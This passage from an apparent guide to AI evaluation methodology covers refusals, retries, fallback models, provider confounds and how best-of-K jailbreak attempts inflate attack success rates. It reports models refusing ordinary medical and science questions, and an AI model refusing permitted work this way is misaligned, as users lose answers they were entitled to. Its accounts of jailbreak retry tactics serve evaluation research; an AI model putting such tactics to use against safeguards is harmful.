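Dropping A's refusals unfairly makes A look worse than B, because all eight refusals came from scenarios 4 and 5. A's 50% therefore covers only scenarios 1 to 3, while B's 40% covers all five. On scenarios 1 to 3 alone, B also misbehaved in 6 of 12 responses, so the models tie. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this correction whenever a task has refusals by repeating comparisons on the items that every compared judge answered. The result applies only to those items, so here it doesn't show how the models compare in scenarios 4 and 5.

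There are too few trials for any of these gaps to be statistically convincing. Still, a reader who saw only one row of the table would infer a definite ranking that a different row would have reversed or removed.

### Why dropping refusals is biased

Models tend to refuse the requests that look most dangerous, so leaving out refusals usually makes the remaining trials unrepresentative. If refusals occurred at random, the answered trials would be a smaller but representative sample, and q would be a fair estimate of how the model behaves when it takes part.

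*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, tested models on 200 items, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin items and 18 of the benign ones. Excluding the refused items would reduce the share of toxin items in its test from 50% to 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, so its test would still be half toxin items. Any difference between the two models' scores could then come from the different mix of items.

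In a larger invented example, a model faces 100 mild scenarios and 100 provocative ones. It answers all the mild ones and misbehaves in 10. It refuses 80 of the provocative ones and misbehaves in 12 of the 20 it answers. Its misbehaviour rate over all requests is 22 of 200, or 11%. If it had answered every provocative scenario and misbehaved at the same rate as in those 20, its overall rate would have been 70 of 200, or 35%. Dropping the refusals gives 22 of 120, or 18%, which is too high for the model as deployed and too low for the model if it never refused.

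Dropping the refusals could overstate or understate A's willing rate, which would be 30% if A would have behaved well in every trial it refused in scenarios 4 and 5, and 70% if it would have misbehaved in all of them. The 50% figure is correct only if A would have misbehaved in exactly half of those trials. B misbehaved in only 2 of its 8 responses to the same scenarios, but this is weak evidence that A's rate is below 50% because A and B are different models.

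Medical researchers face a similar problem in drug trials, where some patients never take the drug and others stop because they feel worse. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, whether or not they took the drug. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the instructions. If the sickest patients stop, leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is. Intention-to-treat estimates the effect of prescribing the drug, which is what a doctor controls. Similarly, a company controls which model it sends requests to, but not which requests the model will answer.

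The comparison is most useful when a study tests one model under two conditions. Suppose a new system prompt doubles the number of refusals. If the study dropped the refusals, it would compare the model's conduct on two different sets of scenarios, and the change in scenarios would account for part of the measured effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same point about rewording a prompt, which can change whether a judge answers at all.

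In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical questions, a version trained to be warm refused 50, and a version trained to be cold refused 710. A filter removed refusals before scoring, so the warm model was scored on almost 600 questions that were removed for the original. If those questions were unusually hard, the warm model would look less accurate for that reason alone. But the original refused only 4.5% of its questions, so the refusals can't have moved its error rate by more than 4.5 percentage points.

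Intention-to-treat analysis supports counting refusals of harmful requests as non-events, but it can't justify scoring a refusal to give an opinion as a "no". A patient who stops taking a drug still lives or dies, so researchers can usually record the outcome. A model's refusal to answer a survey question is more like a patient who can't be traced, because there is no outcome to record, and keeping the trial in the denominator doesn't supply one.

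### Bounds that assume nothing

When the outcome really is missing, researchers can calculate how far it could matter. If k trials out of n showed the behaviour and m have no outcome, the lowest possible rate treats every missing trial as a non-event, and the highest treats every one as an event:

k/n ≤ rate ≤ (k + m)/n

A's rate could be anywhere from 30% (6/20) to 70% (14/20). B's rate of 40% falls inside this range, so ranking the models requires an assumption about the refused trials.

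The gap between the bounds is m/n, the share of trials with no outcome. Running more trials doesn't shrink it. If A refused 800 out of 2,000 requests, its range would still be 40 points wide. The bounds also leave out sampling error. A cautious range that includes it runs from the lower Wilson limit for 6 of 20 to the upper Wilson limit for 14 of 20. That range is 14.5% to 85.5%, even if all the responses are independent.

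These wide bounds correctly show how little the researchers know about A in two of the five scenarios. Authors can narrow them by assuming, for example, that A would have misbehaved no more often in the refused trials than in the answered ones, which would lower the upper limit to 50%. Stating the assumption lets readers decide whether they believe it, which they can't do when it is hidden in the choice of denominator.

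When few answers are missing, the bounds may be narrow enough to rule out any effect on the conclusion. With 2 missing outcomes in 200 trials, for instance, the bounds are only one percentage point apart, and few conclusions would depend on a difference that small.

### Retries and HealthBench-Psych

Researchers often resend failed requests. This is usually harmless after a dropped connection, because the failure has nothing to do with what the model would have said. An exception is a request that times out because the model reasons for too long, which may happen more often in difficult scenarios. Retrying after a refusal changes what the study measures. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, retrying up to nine times and keeping the first answer that isn't a refusal raises its measured compliance rate to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Unlimited retries raise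 it to 100%.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has an unusually clear policy on empty responses. The researchers took 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, and had 20 models respond once to each. Three language models graded the responses against criteria that doctors had written. If a response was empty and had an explicit refusal stop reason, the researchers graded it as it was. They re-requested a response only if it was empty because of a transport failure, and never stored such a failure as the model's output.

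The paper gives two reasons for not resampling refusals. Repeating a request until the model complied would misrepresent how it behaves in deployment, and at temperature 0 a refusal would probably recur anyway. The first reason is strong. In one conversation that Claude Opus 5 refused, a single father asked whether his passing chest pains were just stress or whether he should see a doctor. A real user in his position would have received no answer, and a score based on a later attempt would not have reflected that.

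The second reason doesn't apply to the two models that refused, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, because neither ran at temperature 0. Opus 5 doesn't accept a temperature setting and ran at its default, and Fable 5 has a fixed temperature of 1. But Flathers and colleagues found that the refusals recurred when they repeated the requests, which is better evidence than an argument from temperature.

Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 conversations and Fable 5 refused 3. Excluding these raised Opus 5's score from 0.620 to 0.631 and Fable 5's from 0.591 to 0.594. Both new scores were within the original confidence intervals, and the same five models remained statistically tied at the top, but the order within that group changed. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score in the main table, 0.627, so a leaderboard that excluded refusals could have ranked Opus 5 first because ten of its answers were missing. A fair comparison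 would also remove those ten conversations from Kimi's score. If Opus 5 had earned full marks on all ten, it would have scored about 0.637, so its lead would still have been small.

Grading the empty responses in refused conversations also produced odd scores, from −0.34 to slightly above zero, because HealthBench deducts points for certain failings and some criteria happen to fit an empty response. Flathers and colleagues also counted only refusals that the provider had flagged. According to Anthropic's documentation, these are mostly blocks, and whether to attribute a block to the model or to the service is a separate question. They write that no other model refused, but they can't rule out refusals in ordinary text, which the judges would have graded like any other answer.

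Some retries happen without researchers writing code for them. Anthropic lets customers turn on a fallback, which automatically sends a blocked request to another Claude model, and Inspect offers the same option. This suits a product whose users want an answer, but in an evaluation of Fable 5 it could mean that some answers came from Opus 4.8. After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour, and those responses lack the usual marker showing where the model changed. Each response still names the model that produced it. Researchers testing a single model can avoid the problem by leaving fallbacks off, or detect it by checking the model name in every response.

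A good way to report retries is to give the result with and without them, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on them. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) did this for 1,273 questions. One analysis scored every failed first call as incorrect, even if a retry succeeded. Another kept only the questions for which both compared systems had given valid answers.

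Evaluations also need a rule for answers cut off at the length limit. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) recovered choices from the first line of such answers, but reported them separately and left them out of the main analysis. In a pilot, the researchers had found that the truncated text wandered off task instead of merely stopping early, so the first line might not have been a real answer. They also decided beforehand to exclude any model that engaged with fewer than a fifth of 50 trial questions. All eight models passed. If some had failed, the results would have described only models that are willing to state preferences.

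### What to disclose about missing answers

Reports should give the number of attempted trials for each model and condition, and break it down into answers, refusals, partial answers, blocks, empty or truncated responses, technical failures and responses without a verdict. For A, this would be 20 attempts, 12 answers and 8 refusals. Most of the other categories will be zero in a small study, and one sentence can cover them. A breakdown by scenario is just as important when refusals cluster, because eight refusals from two scenarios mean something different from eight spread over all five.

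Authors should state how they identified refusals and whether a person read them. When an evaluation has only a few dozen responses, someone can read every empty response and every response that the software or the judge classed as a refusal.

Researchers should state in a separate sentence which requests count in the denominator, and ideally they should choose this rule before they see the results. They should also explain how the rule fits the quantity they want to estimate. A rate over all requests suits a claim about what users will encounter, while a rate over answered requests suits a claim about what the model does when it answers. If technical failures remain after retries, the researchers should state whether they count them as missing or as non-events.

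The report should state which events triggered retries, the maximum number of attempts, how many trials used more than one, and which attempt the judge scored. If any fallback was active, the report should also give the number of responses that came from another model.

Authors should report the result under the alternative rule for counting refusals next to the main result, with bounds if the outcomes of the refused requests are unknown. In the invented evaluation, this would add a figure of 50% with refusals excluded and a range of 30% to 70% with their outcomes treated as unknown. The researchers would then have to delete the claim that B misbehaves more than A, or restrict it to the share of all requests that led to misbehaviour in this test.

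## Separating the model from the provider that serves it

The researchers in the invented evaluation accessed A through its maker's interface and B through a reseller, so the 10-point gap they attribute to the models in their draft is also a gap between two companies' services. The service is a confound, which is something other than the factor being studied that differs between the groups and could produce the result by itself. If every patient on a new drug attended one hospital and every patient on the old drug attended another, the hospital would be a confound, because better nursing could explain better survival.

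The researchers really compared two endpoints. An endpoint is a model as served by one provider, with that provider's hardware, numerical precision, filters and default settings. Any of these settings or conditions can change how often a behaviour appears, even when the model's name stays the same.

### Why more trials don't help

Let a and b be the rates that A and B would show under identical conditions. Let d be the number of points that the maker's service adds to a model's rate, and r the number that the reseller's service adds. Either can be negative. The observed gap is then

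(b + r) − (a + d) = (b − a) + (r − d)

The researchers measured only the total difference, 10 points. B could be 10 points worse than A, with no difference between the services. The models could be equally bad, with the reseller adding 10 points more than the maker. B could even be 5 points better than A, if the reseller adds 15 points more than the maker. Statistical adjustment can't show which of these is true, because no two models were tested through the same provider. In a regression, the model and provider columns would be identical, so the software would drop one or report an error.

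Collecting more responses makes the estimate of the total difference between the two endpoints more precise, but doesn't show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the provider. With the 356 responses per model required by the earlier power calculation, the researchers could probably establish that the endpoints differ, but they would know no more about why.

A very large study can have the same problem. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes and offered 104 models, many through OpenRouter and similar services. The team tried to avoid heavily compressed models, but some hosts may use them without saying so, and such choices are "not always controllable or visible" to the site's operators. For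 closed models, the team can't verify whether an answer comes from the model alone or also from routing and processing around it.

Termignon and colleagues call these factors potential confounds in their ranking. They say the ranking may have been unfair to some open models, because open models on the site originally ran without a system prompt, while proprietary models usually come with default instructions. Readers can't tell how many places those models may have lost, and couldn't even with another 250,000 votes collected under the same arrangement.

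### What a provider can change

Makers often release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4, to save memory and money. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so most weights change slightly. Unlike rounding errors from server load, which vary between requests, these changes are the same every time, so repeated trials don't average them out. Nobody can predict whether they will make a particular behaviour more or less common.

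The provider also chooses the chat template. A chat model receives one long string, and the template determines where to put the special markers that separate the instructions, the user's message and the reply. A provider that departs from the maker's template sends the model text in a format it wasn't trained on. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a scan in which 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter deviated from the official template.

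Providers can also add a system prompt that the researcher never sees. Bills sometimes reveal this, because providers charge for input tokens. Parikh asked a range of models for today's date, without a system prompt. The request was billed as 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. Models divide text into tokens differently, but not differently enough to explain a hundredfold gap. The surplus for Grok 4.7 was the same on every message, and most of it came from stored text, which suggests a fixed block of added instructions. All the requests went through OpenRouter, a reseller, so the bill doesn't show whether OpenRouter or the model's maker added the instructions.

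A normal bill doesn't prove that the provider added nothing to the prompt. GPT-5.5 and three other OpenAI models gave the correct date although the bill covered only the question's 11 tokens. Without information about the date, they could only have guessed. In the invented evaluation, A's eight refusals might come from a hidden instruction in its maker's service. If so, the same model on another host might have answered.

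Hosts of the same model also differ in how much text their endpoints accept, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* They treat the limit as a threshold, since an endpoint with too small a limit can't do the task at all. An endpoint that silently drops the oldest text could distort a behavioural evaluation. In a long test of whether a model obeys a rule given at the start, the model could break the rule because the endpoint had dropped it.

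The endpoint also includes safety filters, so the number of blocked requests depends on both the service and the model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns customers that refusal rates are "materially higher" than for earlier Claude models.

OpenRouter sends each request for an open model to one of several hosts, so twenty responses under one model name may come from a mixture of endpoints. One day in October, Parikh sent ten requests for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a host. The bills for four matched an endpoint that Parikh later concluded was serving Google's Gemma 4. If Maverick misbehaved 10% of the time and Gemma 40%, a study with this mixture would report 22% on average, which is wrong for both models. The mixture can also change during the day. In Li and colleagues' data, 77.1% of default routing configurations chose hosts by performance, which depends on how busy the hosts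 are.

Providers can also update an endpoint without renaming it. Li and colleagues compared the first and last weeks of their data and found that several models had become faster, so hosts change their systems after launch. New software or lower precision could affect both speed and answers, but this comparison doesn't show that the answers changed.

### What "with fallback" means

Published scores of Claude models can depend on Anthropic's fallback option, which passes blocked requests to another Claude model.

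Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and ranks them on an Intelligence Index, used the fallback option when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. It gave the model 64.9, the highest score on the index at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The listing named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, and those answers counted towards Fable 5's score.

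When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it used the "default" form of the fallback option, which sent flagged requests to either Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. These two models produced about 4% of the output tokens. Anthropic chooses the substitute according to the reason for the block and doesn't publish the routing for each model. A score listed as "with fallback" therefore belongs to a system of two or three models. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the same two permitted substitutes for Claude Opus 5.5, so a score for Opus 5.5 with fallback can also include answers from either.

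How much the fallback matters depends on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored about 45% by itself. If it did equally well on those questions, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have ranked first without them.

The effect was far larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Vals AI, another testing company, which scored Fable 5 both ways. It scored 93.18% and came second with fallback, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers behind the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%, so a reader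 who saw only the index would have thought the choice of method made little difference.

Behavioural evaluations are probably closer to the GPQA case, because their prompts often look dangerous. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. With fallback switched on, a misuse test in those areas would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

Fallback can also bias comparisons between Claude models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* scores Fable 5.1 at 53 on a later version of the index, with the label "Default Fallback", and Opus 5 at 51 without that label. If Opus 5 ran without a fallback and lost marks for blocked answers, part of the two-point lead came from the fallback rather than the model. Some of Fable 5.1's answers may also have come from Opus 5.

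The same request can have different outcomes on different hosts. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that the institute's testing tool, Inspect, applies the option only on Anthropic's own interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores it and gives a warning. Opus 4.8 would therefore answer a flagged request sent through Anthropic, but the same request would be blocked if sent through Amazon. Even on its own interface, Anthropic returns the original refusal if the substitute model is overloaded.

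### How often endpoints differ

Parikh's audit in October 2026 gives the best evidence on how often the name of an open model on OpenRouter matches the model behind it. It relies on the fact that models have characteristic answers to trivial questions. Asked to name a smell, one model may keep replying "petrichor" while most others choose "lavender". Parikh asked 94 models 96 such questions, eight times each, and stored the counts as profiles. The score of a new set of answers under a given model is

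Σ ln[(n + 0.1)/(N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, N is the number of answers it gave to that question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. Suppose V is 20, and one model said "petrichor" in six of its eight answers while another said it in none of its eight. The two fractions are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so one "petrichor" from an unknown endpoint favours the first model by a factor of 61. The method picks the model with the highest total. In tests on answers kept out of the profiles, it used 40 one-word answers to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

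For the audit, Parikh sent requests to 104 endpoints of 14 open models, pinning each request to one named host so that OpenRouter could not switch it to another. The audit cost $7.20. Four endpoints returned no data, and four more were listed under a model that had no profile, which left 96 endpoints of 13 models. Of these, 92 matched the model they were listed under.

| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of claimed model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
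|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably K2.5 with reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

Three independent signs are strong evidence that the endpoint listed as Maverick was serving a different model. Its answers were nothing like Maverick's, it gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and the provider billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly the counts that Gemma's hosts bill. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by 20 October the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter's list.

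An endpoint can pass the identity check and still answer differently from other hosts of the same model. Parikh found significantly different answers at 22 of the 96 endpoints, and 18 of those 22 were among the 92 that had passed the check. One cause is that some endpoints reason before answering more often than others. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. A study of deception could easily get different rates from those endpoints, even if all of them ran the correct weights.

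The figure of 22 is probably a little too high, because the comparison groups included the mismatched endpoints. The Gemma endpoint, for example, made the two genuine Maverick endpoints look unusual. One-word answers about birds and desserts also don't directly measure deception or harmful compliance. The audit shows that hosts of the same model often behave differently in some respect, but it can't show how much a misbehaviour rate would differ between them.

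Li and colleagues studied other aspects of the service, using data from the last quarter of 2025 on a Chinese platform with 29 providers. Prices for a given model were mostly close to the maker's, while speed, text limits and error handling varied much more. Under 0.3% of requests got slow responses at some providers, compared with nearly 5% at others. Some providers reported failed requests as successes with an empty response body.

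Li and colleagues didn't test whether hosts gave equally good answers or ran identical weights. They also work for the company that runs the platform and sells routing between hosts, so they have an interest in finding large differences. Their results are still a good reason to expect more missing answers from some hosts than from others.

### One model with two scores

The software around a model can matter more than the server it runs on. In September 2026, the foundation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. It used two harnesses, which are programs that pass information between the model and the test. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI features designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between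 requests and to compress long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores also differ in reasoning effort, which was "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. The full results allow a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
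| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points at equal effort. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

Many news outlets soon compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so the like-for-like gap is 55 points, not 92. Astra did much better either way, but if the two models had been closer, the difference in harness could have hidden or reversed the gap.

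ARC-AGI-3 measures ability, so these figures don't apply to behaviour. But in a behavioural test, whether a model keeps up a lie over many turns could well depend on whether the harness preserves its earlier reasoning.

### Designs that help

Pinning the host is the easiest improvement. It keeps a study from mixing hosts and lets other researchers send requests to the same one. It doesn't reveal what the host is serving, as the Gemma endpoint shows. With a closed model, researchers can pin the company but not the server or the model version behind its interface. They also need to switch off two kinds of fallback. OpenRouter's sends a request to another host of the same model, and Anthropic's sends it to another model.

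Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the provider by running both models through both providers. Suppose they did this in the invented evaluation and got the rates below. Only two of these rates come from the draft.

| | Maker's interface | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% (from the draft) | 45% |
| B | 25% | 40% (from the draft) |

A's misbehavior rate is 5 percentage points higher than B's at either provider, and both models' rates are 15 points higher at the reseller than through the maker's interface. The draft would have ranked the models in the wrong order. If B had instead misbehaved 35% of the time through the maker's interface, it would have been worse than A there but better at the reseller, and no ranking would hold for both providers. With 20 responses for each combination of model and provider, chance could produce either pattern, so this design also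 needs large samples.

A's maker is unlikely to offer a rival's model, so the researchers would need two independent hosts that carry both. Such hosts are easy to find for popular open models, and some closed models are also available from several hosts. *Day 0 Support*, from LiteLLM, a company that sells software for reaching many models, lists four hosts that accept an identical request for Claude Opus 5, though a faster mode works only through Anthropic. Even if a closed model behaves the same on all four, its maker may have supplied the same filters or instructions to each, so the matching behavior doesn't show what the model would do without them.

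Researchers can also interleave their requests, alternating between A and B over several days. Anything that affects both endpoints at the same time, such as a busy afternoon on a shared network, then affects both rates about equally. If all of A's requests went out on Monday and all of B's on Friday, a change during the week would look like a difference between models. Interleaving doesn't remove constant differences between providers or prevent one from updating its model halfway through, though a sudden change in the results might reveal an update.

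The strongest check for an open model is to download the weights and run it locally. The researchers then know the precision and the template, and there is no hidden prompt or outside filter. Large models need expensive hardware, but researchers running a small evaluation could rerun a subset of the scenarios. If the local rate is close to the hosted one, the provider probably made little difference. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, so the main evidence of what the company serves is its own account.

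Fingerprint tests like Parikh's are cheap enough for any study that uses a reseller. They are best at catching a substituted model, but they can't recognise a model that isn't among the profiles, and a dishonest host could learn the published questions and send only those to the genuine model. For a closed model, the reference profile has to come from the maker's own service. A match can show that a reseller serves the same model as the maker, or that the maker's service answers much as it did last month, but there is no independent copy to check that service against. Results can also be unclear when the maker is the host, as with the unresolved Mistral endpoint in the audit, which belonged to Mistral.

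### The case for measuring the service

Some evaluators would object to separating the model from its provider, because people use a service with filters, hidden instructions and substitute models, not bare weights. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score for Fable 5 without its classifiers would describe a version the public can't use. Li and colleagues define the thing to be measured as a particular provider's endpoint at a particular time. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, using one harness to compare models on equal terms and another to show what a model can do with its maker's tools.

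This argument is right for a buyer. A company that must choose between A from its maker and B from that reseller wants to know how those two endpoints behave, and why they differ hardly matters. For that purpose, the invented evaluation would have no provider confound, although it would still have too few scenarios.

But the result would apply only to those two services, and only while they stayed the same. It wouldn't help a customer who gets B from another host. It would be misleading as evidence about the risks of releasing B's weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the provider's filters. The draft compares the models themselves, so the researchers have to account for the provider's effect on the results first.

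### What to disclose about the provider

Reports should name the company that received the requests for each model and, if it was a reseller, the host that ran the model. "Through OpenRouter" isn't enough, because it can cover a dozen endpoints. If the researchers didn't pin a host, they should say so and, where their records show it, give the number of responses from each host.

For each endpoint, the report should give the precision the provider declares, or state that it declares none. It should call the precision "declared" unless someone has checked it. The report should also list any filters the provider describes, any system prompt the researchers sent, and the harness they used. Reporting the number of input tokens billed for a short test message is also useful, because an unexpectedly large number suggests hidden text.

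If a score includes answers from fallback models, the report should name those models and give their share of the answers next to the score, because a label such as "with fallback" omits both.

The dates should show whether the researchers tested the models during the same period and whether they interleaved the requests. If they ran a fingerprint test or a local copy of the model, they should report the result even if it was inconclusive.

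Authors should say whether their claim is about the model or the service. In the invented evaluation, the researchers have evidence only about A as served by its maker and B as served by the reseller, on the days they ran the test. They could keep their figures and name both endpoints in the comparison. To make a claim about the models themselves, they would first have to run both on the same set of hosts.

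## Caveats that change the reading of adversarial experiments

In an adversarial experiment, testers try to make a model misbehave. They may send the same request hundreds of times, write scenarios that provoke the behaviour, or arrange for the provider to switch off its filters. Any of these choices can multiply the reported rate, so readers need to know about them to judge what a result means for ordinary use.

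The main result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge marks as met. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because the denominator counts goals, not attacks. A goal such as getting help with a phishing website counts once, whether testers make one attempt or five hundred. Testers therefore need a rule for combining the attempts, and changing only that rule can reverse a ranking.

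Suppose the researchers in the invented evaluation had treated their five scenarios as attack goals, with four attempts at each.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Goal met if at least one of four responses is bad | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Goal met only if all four responses are bad | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

B fails twice as many scenarios as A if one bad response out of four counts as a failure, but fewer than A if all four must be bad, because A's bad responses come from two scenarios and B's are spread over four. The "at least one" rule suits a claim about an attacker who can keep trying, and the average rate of bad responses suits a claim about people who ask once.

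### How retries turn 1% into 98%

Let p be the chance that a single attempt meets the goal. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding and the attacker makes K = 392 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%. The attack success rate is therefore about 98%, although on average 99 out of 100 attempts fail.

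| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

When K × p is well below 1, the success rate is close to K × p, so doubling the number of attempts, K, nearly doubles the rate. A success rate reported without K is therefore nearly impossible to interpret.

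The formula applies to one goal at a time. Some goals are much easier to meet than others, so the average chance per attempt doesn't determine the success rate after many attempts. If two goals out of ten are always met and the other eight never are, the rate stays at 20% however large K is. If all ten have a 20% chance per attempt, 50 attempts at each will almost certainly be enough to meet every one.

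### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that ignored this arithmetic. In it, Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on a version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Their own attack had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established attack, and they concluded that theirs was more effective.

Huang and colleagues generated one response to each finished prompt from the established attack. For their own attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. If every response had the same chance of success, 0.56% would be enough to give an 89% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

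The new attack may still be better, but the two percentages estimate different things, so the gap between them can't show whether it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would give the established attack 392 chances too, using prompts it produces on the way to its final version.

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, or 240,100 responses per model. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

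This happened because higher temperatures spread success across more prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker with many attempts. Suppose that at a low temperature two prompts in ten always succeed and eight never do. At a higher temperature, the two succeed 80% of the time and the eight succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is 20% in both cases, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 20% to 94%. The rerun therefore supports only the narrower claim that varied output helps an attacker who can retry many times.

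Retries can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts at each goal, but gave the baseline, the plain request with nothing added, only one. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2 and reached 83%. Repetition alone therefore did better than most of the other attacks, which had scored below 60% on that model.

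Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing 83% with 88% directly because they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, though they expect the two judges to agree in most cases. Sampling error also limits the comparison, since with 160 requests the Wilson interval for 83% runs from 76% to 88%. The best attack may work better than plain repetition, but the published comparison with a single attempt greatly overstates how much better.

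Some of the requests were also poor tests of safety. Chu and colleagues intended every request to violate a provider's usage policy, yet one asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests in the political activities category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers harmless questions will have a high attack success rate on such a set without doing anything unsafe.

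The models in these experiments are far too old for their rates to apply to current models. The measurement problems don't depend on the model's age, though, and a small evaluation can easily repeat them if it draws several responses per scenario and counts the scenario as a successful attack when any response is bad.

### Judges and the success rate

Attempts also interact with the judge's mistakes. With one attempt per goal, the expected success rate follows the earlier formula for judge error, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). If researchers know the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) for each system, they can work backwards from the reported rate to the true rate, α:

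α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example of two equally safe systems that scored 60% and 46%, the first system has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. The second has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives (46 − 16)/(76 − 16), also 50%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose researchers hand-check 20 failed attempts against the first system and find that the judge wrongly flagged 6. The Wilson interval for the false positive rate (FPR) then runs from about 15% to 52%, so the corrected success rate could be from 21% to 60%, even if the other two figures are exact. In a small evaluation, it may be better to have people score every response.

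Over many attempts, the judge's false positives accumulate in the same way as small chances of success. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the expected reported success rate is 1% for one attempt. It rises to 98% for 392 attempts if the judge scores them all and one flag is enough. The inflation would usually be smaller in practice, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar responses. Still, someone should read the response behind each reported success in a best-of-K test.

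Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases in which the judge changed the result. In one, a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. In another, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of behaving safely for harmful output, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair if the judge's mistakes fall mainly on one of them.

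### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

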